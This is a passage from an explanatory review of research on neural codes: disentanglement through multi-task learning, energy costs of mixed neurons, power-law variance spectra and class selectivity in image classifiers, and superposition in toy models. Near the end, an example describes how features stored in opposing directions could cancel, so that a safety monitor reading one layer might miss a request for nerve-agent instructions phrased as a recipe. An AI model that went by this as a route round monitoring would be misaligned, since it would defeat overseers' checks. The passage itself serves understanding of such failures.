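Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a related result for systems that gather noisy evidence over time. A system that gives the correct probability for each answer must encode an estimate of all K variables if it performs at least K tasks whose boundaries cover every direction in the space.

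The proof relies on a probability carrying more information than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose there are two variables, and the estimate of each has a standard error of 1. The first task asks whether x₁ is positive, and the system gives a probability of 84 percent. This puts the estimate one standard error above the boundary, so x₁ is about 1. The second task asks whether x₁ + x₂ is positive, and the system gives a probability of 50 percent. This puts the estimate on the boundary, so x₂ is about −1. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 100 percent and would reveal only which side of the boundary the variables are on.

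With common output functions, the estimate is approximately linear in the network's activity. A readout trained on a few conditions may still fail to transfer, because it may rely on other directions that happen to work in those conditions. But Vafidis and colleagues found that trained recurrent networks generalized to new regions of the space, although their units were sparse and mixed. Networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generalized even better.

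### When variables get their own neurons

Johnston and Fusi point out that none of this requires pure neurons, because rotating a code leaves its geometry unchanged. Some brain areas do contain fairly pure neurons, however, and *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on energy.

Firing rates cannot be negative, so a neuron whose activity must both rise and fall needs a baseline rate. If two independent variables are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, two pure neurons, each coding one variable, each need a baseline of 1. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and each needs a baseline of √2. With energy measured as average squared activity, the pure code uses 2.67 units in total and the rotated code uses 4.67.

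More generally, let neuron j give variable k a weight of Mⱼₖ, and let each variable have variance σ² and range from −a to a. If the total variance of the neurons is fixed at C, the lowest possible energy for a given set of weights is

(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

The second term is the cost of mixing. It is zero only if no neuron responds to more than one variable.

Whittington and colleagues later corrected a second theorem, about networks that must reconstruct their inputs. It holds only for codes that are linear in the variables. In their counterexample, a nonlinearly mixed code carries the same information with half the energy of the best linear code. The theory therefore explains why neurons might avoid linear mixing but does not rule out nonlinear mixing. In their simulations of nonlinear networks, early layers were mixed and later layers gradually separated the variables.

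Independence is also a stronger condition than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that the most important factor is whether extreme values occur together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and again range from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries x₁ + x₂ needs a baseline of 2 if both variables can be −1 at once. That baseline uses 4 units of energy, compared with 2 for a pair of pure neurons. If the sum never falls below −1.2, the baseline uses only 1.44 units, and mixing takes less energy.

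Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks. Removing the corners of the joint range caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left the corners in place. This may also explain why two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, gave different results. In one, rewards stayed in fixed places and the cells' firing shifted towards them. In the other, some rewards appeared at random places and the cells kept a pure code for location. Simulated neurons also coded location and reward separately until every room had fixed rewards.

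The theory implies that a mixed code can fail on new combinations of variables. Suppose a network has learned the more efficient mixed code, and an input arrives with both variables at −1. The mixed neuron should fall to −0.8, but it stops at 0, so a readout gives the sum as −1.2 instead of −2. Two pure neurons would have represented this input correctly. A yes-or-no readout might still be correct, but one that depends on the exact value would be wrong. In this case, the mixing indicates that the training data lacked the combination on which the code fails.

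Some apparent mixing comes from the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal in which a separate group of neurons tracked each of three objects with correlated positions. The neurons for the third object would look mixed to an experimenter who knew about only the other two.

### Evidence from other networks

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They looked for two parts of a network's activity such that removing either part impaired only one of two tasks, and scored how cleanly this worked. In networks whose units could have positive or negative activity, the score was 0 for groups of neurons, 0.37 for groups of directions after a rotation, and 0.47 when the directions did not have to be perpendicular. In networks with only positive activity, groups of neurons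 already scored 0.59, which fits the energy theory.

Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in vision models and grammar from meaning in language models. They tested the separations by checking which inputs lay close together along each set of directions. This test shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but it is weaker evidence that the models use them separately.

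Forcing variables into separate units can help too. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) describes networks with groups of units that compete to be active. Readouts from these groups generalized better than readouts from an entangled code, and the gap was larger when a pair of values had been missing from training. The comparison does not show whether pure units would also outperform an abstract code with mixed units.

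A network can perform well without a brain-like code. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* reports that mice developed distinct neural codes for the same sight in different hidden situations. Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and most recurrent networks predicted the next input accurately without developing such distinct codes. Their activity only had to differ along the directions that the readout used to make predictions.

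In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) found that learning many tasks may not protect a model during later training. He trained small transformers on seven geometry tasks about 5,075 cities, without giving them the coordinates. The model that learned all seven tasks developed a clear internal map. Park then added 100 invented cities and trained the model further on pairs of tasks. When a pair included measuring distances, the model used the new cities less well in other tasks than expected. A readout trained to locate the old cities on the map also made errors on the new cities that were nearly ten times as large as after training on other pairs. Including the invented cities from the beginning avoided the problem, so their location did not cause it.

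### Equal mixing, unequal transfer

Given these results, the proportion of mixed units should be of little help in predicting whether a model generalizes to new combinations if we already know which tasks it learned and how much training changed its hidden code. The units in a lazy network and the context-specific units in a rich one are both mixed, but only the context-specific units suppress irrelevant features.

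A direct test would train networks of the same size on the same inputs while varying the number of tasks and the starting weights. Researchers would count the mixed units, then test linear readouts on combinations the networks had not seen. The results would test the prediction that the tasks and the learning regime forecast transfer better than the count does.

For example, suppose one moderation model learns only to label messages as threatening or harmless, while another also learns many tasks that depend on a threat's severity, its target and the sender's intent. If a developer later trains a readout for severity on each model, the second model's readout will probably transfer better, for instance to targets missing from its training data, even if both models have equally many mixed units.

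Language models learn to predict text on many subjects, which probably works like training on many tasks. Variables that matter to many of these predictions are the best candidates for an abstract code. It is less certain that rare variables would get one, and they are also the most likely to end up in superposition. The energy theory is of little help in that case, because it assumes at least as many neurons as variables.

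## Brain-like codes tested in image classifiers

Researchers have trained image classifiers to share a property of brain activity, then checked whether the classifiers became more reliable. The two properties tested are how variance is spread across the dimensions of a code and how strongly single units prefer one class of image. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used small networks, so their accuracy figures are outdated, but the comparisons between networks are still useful.

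### Variance in the mouse visual cortex

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake mice, which saw large sets of images, including 2,800 natural photographs. They then divided the responses into principal components, ranked from most to least variance. The variance λₙ of the nth component followed a power law:

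λₙ ∝ 1/nᵅ, with α close to 1

The tenth component therefore had about a tenth of the variance of the first. If a code with 1,000 components followed this rule exactly, the first 10 would hold 39 percent of the variance and the last 900 would hold 31 percent. A larger exponent α would concentrate the variance in fewer dimensions.

The power-law pattern in the neurons' responses remained when Stringer and colleagues removed the natural images' power-law structure, which suggests that the pattern did not simply come from the images.

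They suggest that the exponent reflects a compromise between efficiency, which is greatest when a code's responses are high-dimensional and uncorrelated, and robustness, which is greatest when they are correlated and lower-dimensional. They proved that if the variance fell more slowly than a certain rate, the code could not be smooth, and tiny changes in the image could dominate the response.

A stimulus with one dimension, such as the angle θ of a line, shows why. The population's response to θ can be a sum of waves, cos nθ and sin nθ, where larger n means finer detail and wave n has a variance proportional to 1/nᵅ. A small change δ in the angle changes wave n in proportion to nδ, so the squared change in the whole response is proportional to

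δ² Σₙ n²/nᵅ

As the number of waves grows, this sum stays finite only if α is greater than 3. If α is 2 and there are 1,000 waves, the 990 finest hold less than 6 percent of the variance but produce 99 percent of the squared change.

With d stimulus dimensions, the number of waves up to a given frequency grows as the dth power of that frequency. The nth component therefore has a frequency of about n^(1/d), and the condition becomes

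α > 1 + 2/d

The bound is 3 for one dimension, 2 for two and 1.2 for ten. Natural images vary in so many ways that their bound is close to 1, and the exponent in mouse cortex was also about 1. Stringer and colleagues also confirmed that the exponent was larger for image sets with fewer dimensions.

The theorem has two limits that matter for artificial networks. First, it describes what happens as the number of neurons becomes infinite, whereas a finite network always has finite sensitivity. Second, a steep spectrum does not guarantee stability. If a single unit switches from 0 to 1 when its input crosses a threshold, much as a classifier's final decision does, all the variance is in one component, but a tiny change in the input near the threshold still flips the output.

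### Training networks to have the same spectrum

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, imposed the 1/n pattern on networks that classified handwritten digits. Let γₙ be the variance that component n should have if the spectrum follows 1/n from the tenth component onwards. For each of these components, they added a penalty proportional to

(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)

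The first term penalizes any departure from the target, and the second applies only when the variance is too high. A component with 10 percent too much variance adds 0.11 to the penalty, while one with 10 percent too little adds 0.01. The penalty therefore mainly discourages spectra that fall too slowly.

Nassar and colleagues tested the networks with two gradient-based attacks, which use a network's gradients to find changes to an image that increase its error. The fast gradient sign method brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction would increase the network's error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, 40 in this study, and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit. None of the networks were trained on images altered in these ways.

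| Network | Layers with the penalty | Resistance to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | that layer | higher |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | last only | unchanged |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | all | higher |
| Convolutional | last only | higher |
| Convolutional | all | higher, about as much as with the last only |

In the network with three fully connected layers, forcing the second layer to have a flat spectrum made the network more fragile, and a 1/n spectrum in the last layer did not repair the damage. Measuring only the last hidden layer's spectrum could therefore miss a weakness that arises in an earlier layer.

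Other results make it doubtful that the 1/n spectrum itself protected the networks. Nassar and colleagues trained some networks with a penalty on the Jacobian, which here measures how much the error changes when each pixel changes. These networks resisted attacks better, although their spectra did not follow 1/n.

The 1/n penalty also made the single-hidden-layer network higher-dimensional, so it needed many more components than an ordinary network to reach 90 percent of the variance. The smoothness theorem gives a reason to avoid too much variance in fine components, but it doesn't explain why a network would benefit from spreading its variance over more components.

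### Whether 1/n is the right target

Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, imposed a range of exponents on neural networks. In fully connected networks, exponents of about 2 to 3 improved accuracy and resistance to attacks. In convolutional networks, lower exponents gave the best accuracy and resistance for handwritten digits. For small colour photographs, lower exponents gave the best accuracy but higher ones gave the best resistance. The exponent found in the mouse was therefore not the best for every network and task.

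Networks trained without a spectral penalty fit the theory somewhat better. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary image classifiers with versions trained to withstand attacks in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*. The resistant versions had higher exponents, though still well below 1. Their preferences for coarse or fine patterns were closer to those of the macaque primary visual cortex, and they predicted its neural responses better. The macaque exponent was close to 1, but was estimated from only 166 neurons. The comparison does not show that the steeper spectrum and the resistance are causally linked, because training against attacks could have produced each separately.

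*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) also found that variance falls more slowly in the intermediate layers of artificial networks than in mouse or macaque visual cortex. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) attributes conventionally trained networks' weak resistance to adversarial attacks to a slow decline in variance across their later components.

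*Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) found that, across three types of image network, features with power-law exponents closer to 1 tended to work better when researchers reused them for another task. This result is more relevant to ordinary generalization than tests against attacks are, but it is a correlation, and Gerum and colleagues' results suggest that the best exponent varies with the task.

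The biological target has also become less certain. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) reports that two exponents describe the mouse data better than one, with a faster decline among the later components, which makes the code substantially lower-dimensional than Stringer and colleagues had thought. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* applied a different method to Stringer and colleagues' data and still found about 150 dimensions, so the code is not simple. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law in people. A faster decline in mice would be compatible with the smoothness bound, but it would weaken the idea that the cortex sits right at that bound.

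A code beyond that edge can still be useful to a suitable decoder. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, calculated how precisely a population with random noise could convey a stimulus. Precision fell as the exponent rose above the bound but was constant below it. A good decoder can rely on the coarse waves, which remain intact, and give little weight to the fine ones. In their account, the brain stays near the bound because a flatter spectrum would use more energy without conveying more information.

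Their result concerns random noise and the best possible decoder. A trained classifier may instead rely on the fine components, and an attacker can target whichever components the classifier uses. Robustness could therefore depend on the readout, even when the spectrum is the same.

### Raising and lowering class selectivity

The second property concerns single units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure that neuroscientists use to describe how strongly a neuron prefers certain stimuli:

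selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. The result is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

A unit with low selectivity can still be informative. With 100 equally common classes, a unit that responds equally to 50 of them and not to the rest has a selectivity of 0.34, but it provides one bit of information about the class. A unit that responds to a single class has a selectivity of 1 and provides 0.08 bits on average.

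Morcos and colleagues silenced units in trained networks and measured how much performance dropped. Highly selective units were no more important than others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, more selective units tended to be less important (correlation −0.43). Networks that generalized better also tended to tolerate the loss of more units.

Silencing units after training has a drawback, because other units may duplicate what the silenced ones do. It also can't show whether a network needs selective units in order to learn. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training, using the loss function

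loss = classification error − s × average selectivity

A negative s favours less selective units, and a positive s favours more selective ones. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, average selectivity was 0.35 when s was 0. Reducing it to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell further when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, eventually to about 25 percent.

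Reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy in every network. In one trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2 percent.

A network could reduce the selectivity penalty by rotating its code, which would make each unit less selective but leave the geometry unchanged. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective, so the penalty had done more than rotate the code.

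### Corruptions and attacks favour different networks

*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that the same penalty had opposite effects on two kinds of robustness. The first was robustness to natural corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. Lower selectivity raised average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5 to 17 percent, and it helped with all 15 types of corruption. The advantage remained when Leavitt and Morcos controlled for accuracy on clean images.

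The second test used the same two types of gradient-based attack as Nassar and colleagues. As the attacks grew stronger, the *more* selective networks kept more of their accuracy. Such attacks can fail merely because a network's gradients are unhelpful to the attacker, but this did not fully explain the difference.

Training networks to be more robust also changed how selective their units were. A method that improves robustness to image corruptions made units less selective, while training on adversarial images made them more selective. Selectivity made almost no difference on a third test, which used unaltered photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers.

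Leavitt and Morcos explain the split through dimensionality. Less selective networks had higher-dimensional codes in their early layers, and the effects of input changes spread across more dimensions. Their units also responded to small changes more consistently from one image to the next, which lets an attacker alter more units at once.

In a simple classifier, one code can resist random noise better than another but resist attacks worse. Suppose one strong cue is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while each of 100 weak cues is 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs. One readout uses only the strong cue, and another adds up the weak ones. Each answers "cat" if its total is positive. The table compares the two readouts under random noise and under an attack that can shift every cue.

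| Readout | Total for a cat | Errors with random noise of 0.5 in each cue | Total after an attack shifts each cue by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong cue | 1 | 2.3% | 0.7, still correct |
| 100 weak cues | 20 | 0.003% | −10, wrong |

Random errors in the weak cues mostly cancel out, but an attacker can make all of them point the same way.

Calling a network "robust" is therefore incomplete without naming the disturbance. Suppose a company is choosing between versions of a classifier that blocks violent images. Tests on blurred and compressed photographs would show how each version handles ordinary uploads, but could lead the company to choose the one that is easier to fool on purpose. Nassar and colleagues saw a similar reversal in convolutional networks, where the Jacobian penalty protected better against attacks but the 1/n penalty protected better against white noise.

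The split also complicates the prediction that networks that magnify small changes will handle noisy inputs worse. The less selective networks had larger Jacobians, which here measure how much the outputs change with the input, yet they handled natural corruptions better. The Jacobian covers image changes in every direction, including many that blur or fog would never produce. A developer who wants to predict performance on blurred images should measure how the network responds to slight blurring rather than to small changes in general.

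In Nassar and colleagues' single-hidden-layer networks, the higher-dimensional code resisted attacks better, while in Leavitt and Morcos's networks it resisted them worse. The two studies used different networks, images and measures of dimensionality, so a developer also could not use the number of dimensions alone to predict which of two models is easier to attack.

### Neither property measures superposition

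These experiments provide little direct evidence about superposition, because neither the variance spectrum nor class selectivity measures the number of features. Shi and colleagues measure the degree of superposition as the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover to a stated accuracy.

Two layers can have the same spectrum but differ on this measure. If a two-dimensional layer represents two independent features with equal variance along perpendicular directions, each component holds half of the variance. The same is true of the layer that arranges five features around a circle, with one present at a time and all equally common, but only this second layer is in superposition.

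Class selectivity can mislead in other ways. Rotating the code can by itself lower the score, and the measure ignores features that are not classes, such as textures and edges, even if a layer represents hundreds of them in shared directions. A unit can also score low without being mixed. For example, a unit that responds only to brightness has pure selectivity, but its class selectivity will be close to 0 if all classes are equally bright on average.

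### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, came closer to testing the effect of packing features together. They replaced each neuron in a partly trained network with two or more smaller neurons and divided its inputs among them. They then removed some small weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same, and gave the expanded and original networks the same amount of further training.

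The simplest task had 32 inputs, each on or off, in eight groups of four. The correct answer was yes if every input in at least one group was on, and each group counted as a feature. The original network had eight neurons and reached 78.7 percent accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4 percent when the split kept each group's inputs together, and to 88.7 percent when the split was random.

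Random splits help because two features rarely end up in the same small neuron. A neuron that keeps each input with probability 1/2 has a 1 in 256 chance of keeping all eight inputs for two features. The split doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of these collisions falls to 1/128 of what it was. But each feature also needs at least one neuron that keeps all four of its inputs. With 16 small neurons, a random split provides only about one such neuron per feature on average, which may explain why it did less well here.

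Kong and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. Splitting improved accuracy most when the original network had few neurons, and the gains persisted in larger networks if the number of classes also grew. On these tasks, random splits did about as well as splits designed to keep related inputs together. Either reducing collisions matters more than assigning each feature correctly, or the method for finding related inputs did not identify the network's real features.

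This supports the idea that interference can limit accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about superposition itself. In the simplest task, the original network had eight neurons for eight features, so it could have given each feature its own neuron, but training produced neurons that mixed features. Tasks with more features than neurons are a better test. Splitting helped there too, although the gains levelled off at about 16 features for eight neurons.

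The networks with higher accuracy also had less similar weights from neuron to neuron, which Kong and colleagues interpret as reduced interference. But part of this change happens automatically, because splitting neurons randomly in two leaves the small neurons with fewer shared inputs. This roughly halves the average cosine similarity between the weights of different original neurons before any further training. Kong and colleagues provide a better control by comparing their networks with ones that had the same number of small neurons and nonzero weights but did not keep the inputs separate. These generally did worse, so the gain did not come only from having more neurons.

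The split networks were more accurate on test images similar to the training images. That is not enough to predict how they would handle corrupted or adversarial images, since lower selectivity helped with corruptions but hurt under attack. Testing networks with the same number of nonzero weights on both kinds of images would show whether reducing interference helps on unfamiliar inputs.

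## Small models that pack many features into few dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of the features in an image classifier, so it is hard to tell which features share a direction or which inputs will make them interfere. Researchers avoid this problem by generating the features themselves and training a small network to store them. They can then check directly when packing features together helps and when it fails.

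### How training arrives at superposition

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses d features into m dimensions as h = Wf, then tries to reconstruct their values:

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The bias bᵢ shifts the readout for feature i before the ReLU. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction, and errors on important features count more.

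Without the ReLU, a network stores only the m most important features, because it gains nothing by representing more. With the ReLU, the number of features it stores depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues found that networks with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and then in a pentagon.

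Sparsity has this effect because sparse features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present in 5 percent of inputs, then 90 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. On such an input, interference can only produce false signals at the readouts for the absent features. The ReLU removes negative signals, and a negative bias can remove small positive ones.

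In a pentagon of directions with length 1, each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two features. If the directions are lengthened to 1.2 and the bias is set to −0.45, a lone feature with a value of 1 produces an output of 1, and every absent feature produces 0. However, these settings shrink weaker features. A lone feature with a value of 0.5 produces an output of only 0.28, and one below about 0.31 produces 0.

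Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature receives:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ ⟨ŵᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

Here ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. Dᵢ is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/5 for each feature in a pentagon and 0 for a dropped feature. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the average Dᵢ stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, which suggests that opposite pairs are common in these toy models.

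Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how much superposition can reduce the loss. Their model has m dimensions and uses an odd power k, such as a cube, in place of the ReLU. It has more than mᵏ independent features, each present with probability p. Without superposition, the largest possible reduction in the loss is proportional to pm. With superposition, it is proportional to pmᵏ if p is below about 1/mᵏ. For a cube and 10 dimensions, superposition can therefore reduce the loss about 100 times as much, up to a constant factor, when each feature is present in fewer than one input in 1,000. The proof is about average error at that sparsity, so it doesn't cover inputs in which more features appear at once.

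### When two packed features start to occur together

The layer described earlier that stores two yes-or-no features as h = f₁ − f₂ detects neither when both are present. How much this matters depends on how often the two features occur together.

Suppose features 1 and 2 each appear in 5 percent of training inputs, independently of each other. Then 5 percent of the inputs that contain feature 1 also contain feature 2, and the readout misses feature 1 in exactly those inputs. After release, each feature still appears in 5 percent of inputs, but half of the inputs that contain feature 1 now also contain feature 2. The readout therefore misses feature 1 in half of the inputs that contain it.

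The table compares this layer with two others. One stores only feature 1 and always reports feature 2 as absent. The other gives each feature its own dimension but randomly misses 5 percent of each feature's appearances. The loss is the average squared error, summed over both features.

| Layer | Loss in training | Loss after release | Feature 1 missed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0.005 | 0.05 | 5%, 50% |
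| Feature 1 only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0%, 0% |
| Separate dimensions, random misses | 0.005 | 0.005 | 5%, 5% |

The average training loss does not show which layer will fail after release, because the first and third layers have the same loss and only one of them fails. Testing on new inputs with the same pattern of co-occurrence would not show this either. A developer would have to look separately at the inputs that contain both features, which are only one in 400 of the training inputs.

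Training favours the packed layer because its training loss is a tenth of that of the layer that drops feature 2. The packed layer loses this advantage after release. Packing two equally common features gives a lower loss than dropping one only if each appears with the other less than half the time.

The training data also influences which features share a dimension. When Elhage and colleagues made some features co-occur, the networks tended to store them in perpendicular directions. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, especially in opposite directions. This is efficient for the training data, but interference would be strongest on new inputs that combine those overlapping features.

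For example, a language model's training data may contain many recipes and some texts about nerve agents, but almost no recipes for nerve agents. A layer that stored the recipe feature and the nerve-agent feature in opposite directions would work well until someone asked for nerve-agent instructions written as a recipe. The two features could then cancel, and a safety monitor that read only this layer might detect neither.

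### Connections that matter little in training

A trained language model can contain interference that barely affects the training loss. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer that passes information through 256 dimensions but has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments). The researchers rewrote its 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and estimated how much each connection affected the model's predictions.

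The token "IN" has its strongest direct connection to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection only makes predictions worse, but the harm is small because other parts of the model usually outweigh it. It probably exists because so many connections have to share 256 dimensions.

Removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1 percent less probability. Removing 85 percent raised the loss by 0.1 nats. These measurements used text like the training data. A connection that is harmless because other signals outweigh it could become harmful in text where those signals are missing. Testing the full and pruned models on unfamiliar text would show how often this happens.

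### Wider layers and lower loss

The best evidence that superposition is useful comes from the relationship between a model's width and its loss. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy models of different widths on features with unequal frequencies. In many of their experiments, the frequency of the ith most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α.

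The strength of superposition depended on weight decay, a part of training that normally shrinks a network's weights. Ordinary weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the network stored the most frequent features and dropped most others. Reversing it, so that training pulled every feature direction towards length 1, produced strong superposition, in which the network stored nearly all features.

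Under weak superposition, most of the error came from dropped features. In the ideal case with α above 1, the loss falls with width m as 1/m^(α−1). Under strong superposition, the error came from overlaps, and the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns, because the squared inner product of two random unit vectors averages 1/m. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by about 13 percent under weak superposition and by half under strong superposition. When the frequencies fell very steeply, with α above about 1.5, the loss under strong superposition fell faster than 1/m.

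Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and analysed the final layer, which turns activations into a score for each token. The part of the loss that depends on width, m, fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the toy model's prediction. Shi and colleagues point out that this result supports an account of the final layer but does not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

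The result also describes an average over familiar inputs. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and random feature directions of length 1. If k other features are present, each with a value of 1, the interference at each readout has a typical size of √(k/1,000). With 10 features, this is 0.1, and a readout with a threshold of 0.5 almost never detects a feature that is absent. With 250 features, it is 0.5, and about 16 percent of the absent features appear to be present. A layer that works well on inputs with few features could therefore fail on inputs with many, even if no pair of features is unusual.

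Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. They caution that two models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in abilities such as reasoning. Such models might also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### Interference between words that occur together

If two features usually occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other. Interference from an overlap between their directions can then improve the reconstruction, whereas in the cases so far it was an error to tolerate or filter out.

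Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* using Wikipedia text. They trained a version of the toy model on 10,000 features, each recording whether a particular common word appeared in a passage. The network placed related words near each other, so that "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". The names of the months formed a circle, because each month tends to appear with its neighbours in the calendar.

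The network relied heavily on context to reconstruct the word "Beatles". It hardly reconstructed the word at all when "Beatles" was the only word in the input, but across real passages it accounted for more than half of the variance in whether the word was present. In 81 percent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the word's reconstruction. A negative bias helped prevent false alarms in passages about similar subjects that did not mention the band.

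These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who used weight decay to suppress superposition, while Prieto and colleagues found that it encouraged this helpful kind. The difference probably comes from whether the features are correlated. Weight decay penalizes long feature directions. When features are independent, as in Liu and colleagues' toy model, a network does best by dropping rare ones. If they are correlated, it can represent them with shorter directions that reinforce one another.

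Helpful interference can also be risky. Suppose two features almost always occur together and a layer stores both along the same direction in one dimension, so that each readout gives (f₁ + f₂)/2. The table compares this code with one that stores the features in opposite directions.

| Features present | Readouts with opposite directions | Readouts with the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
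| Feature 1 only | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Feature 2 only | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The first code fails when features that used to appear separately begin to appear together, and the second fails when the reverse happens. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that interference will match the signal less well if the correlations differ from those in training. Their test passages came from the same collection as the training passages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

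Features too rare to get a nearly independent direction are most at risk. For example, a model might recognize a dangerous chemical mainly through the technical vocabulary that usually surrounds its name. If a user mentioned the chemical in a casual message, the signal could be much weaker, even though the name was in the training data.

### Faster training in a teacher-student model

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether superposition speeds up learning. In the paper's model, a fixed "teacher" multiplies each of 1,024 features by its own constant (1/i^b for feature i), and a "student" network learns to give the same outputs. Feature i appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^a.

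A student with 1,024 dimensions learned the features roughly in order of frequency. Chen and colleagues showed that its loss falls with training time t as

1/t^((a + 2b − 1)/a)

They then gave the student fewer dimensions, using random feature directions that stayed fixed during training. In the middle of training, its loss fell approximately as 1/t, whatever the values of a and b. The directions overlapped, which mixed the features, so the student learned common and rare ones at the same time.

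With a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent rises from 0.09 to about 1. Halving the loss then takes about twice as many steps instead of about 2,000 times as many. This improvement does not last, because the narrow layer eventually limits how low the loss can go.

The acceleration depends on the teacher, although Chen and colleagues describe it as universal. If b is 0.5, their formula gives an exponent of 1 without superposition, whatever the value of a, so packing does not improve the exponent. Besides having fewer dimensions, the packed student has a bias and a ReLU that the wide student lacks, and its exponent was 1 only when it had both. A wide student with the same bias and ReLU would be a better control.

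Finding the same acceleration in language models would not show that they generalize better. The student kept receiving new examples from one distribution, and its loss measured how quickly it fitted that distribution.

### Storing examples instead of features

When training data are limited, a network can also store whole examples in superposition. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the toy model on datasets ranging from a handful of examples to many thousands. The model had 10,000 features, each absent from 99.9 percent of inputs, and only two dimensions. They scaled every example to the same length, which makes memorization easier.

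When the network was trained on few examples, its feature directions were scattered irregularly, but its activations for the training examples formed a regular polygon. In effect, the network had given each example its own direction. Many examples can share a few dimensions without interfering, because the network never receives two of them at once. But a direction for one training example is of little use for a new input.

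With many examples, the network instead stored five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, its loss on new examples rose and then fell as the dataset grew, a pattern called double descent. Two outside researchers reproduced it, though the transitions in one replication came at different dataset sizes.

Superposition occurs in both regimes, and both can produce tidy polygons. Whether a network has learned something general depends on whether the packed directions represent features or individual examples, and the degree of packing does not show which.

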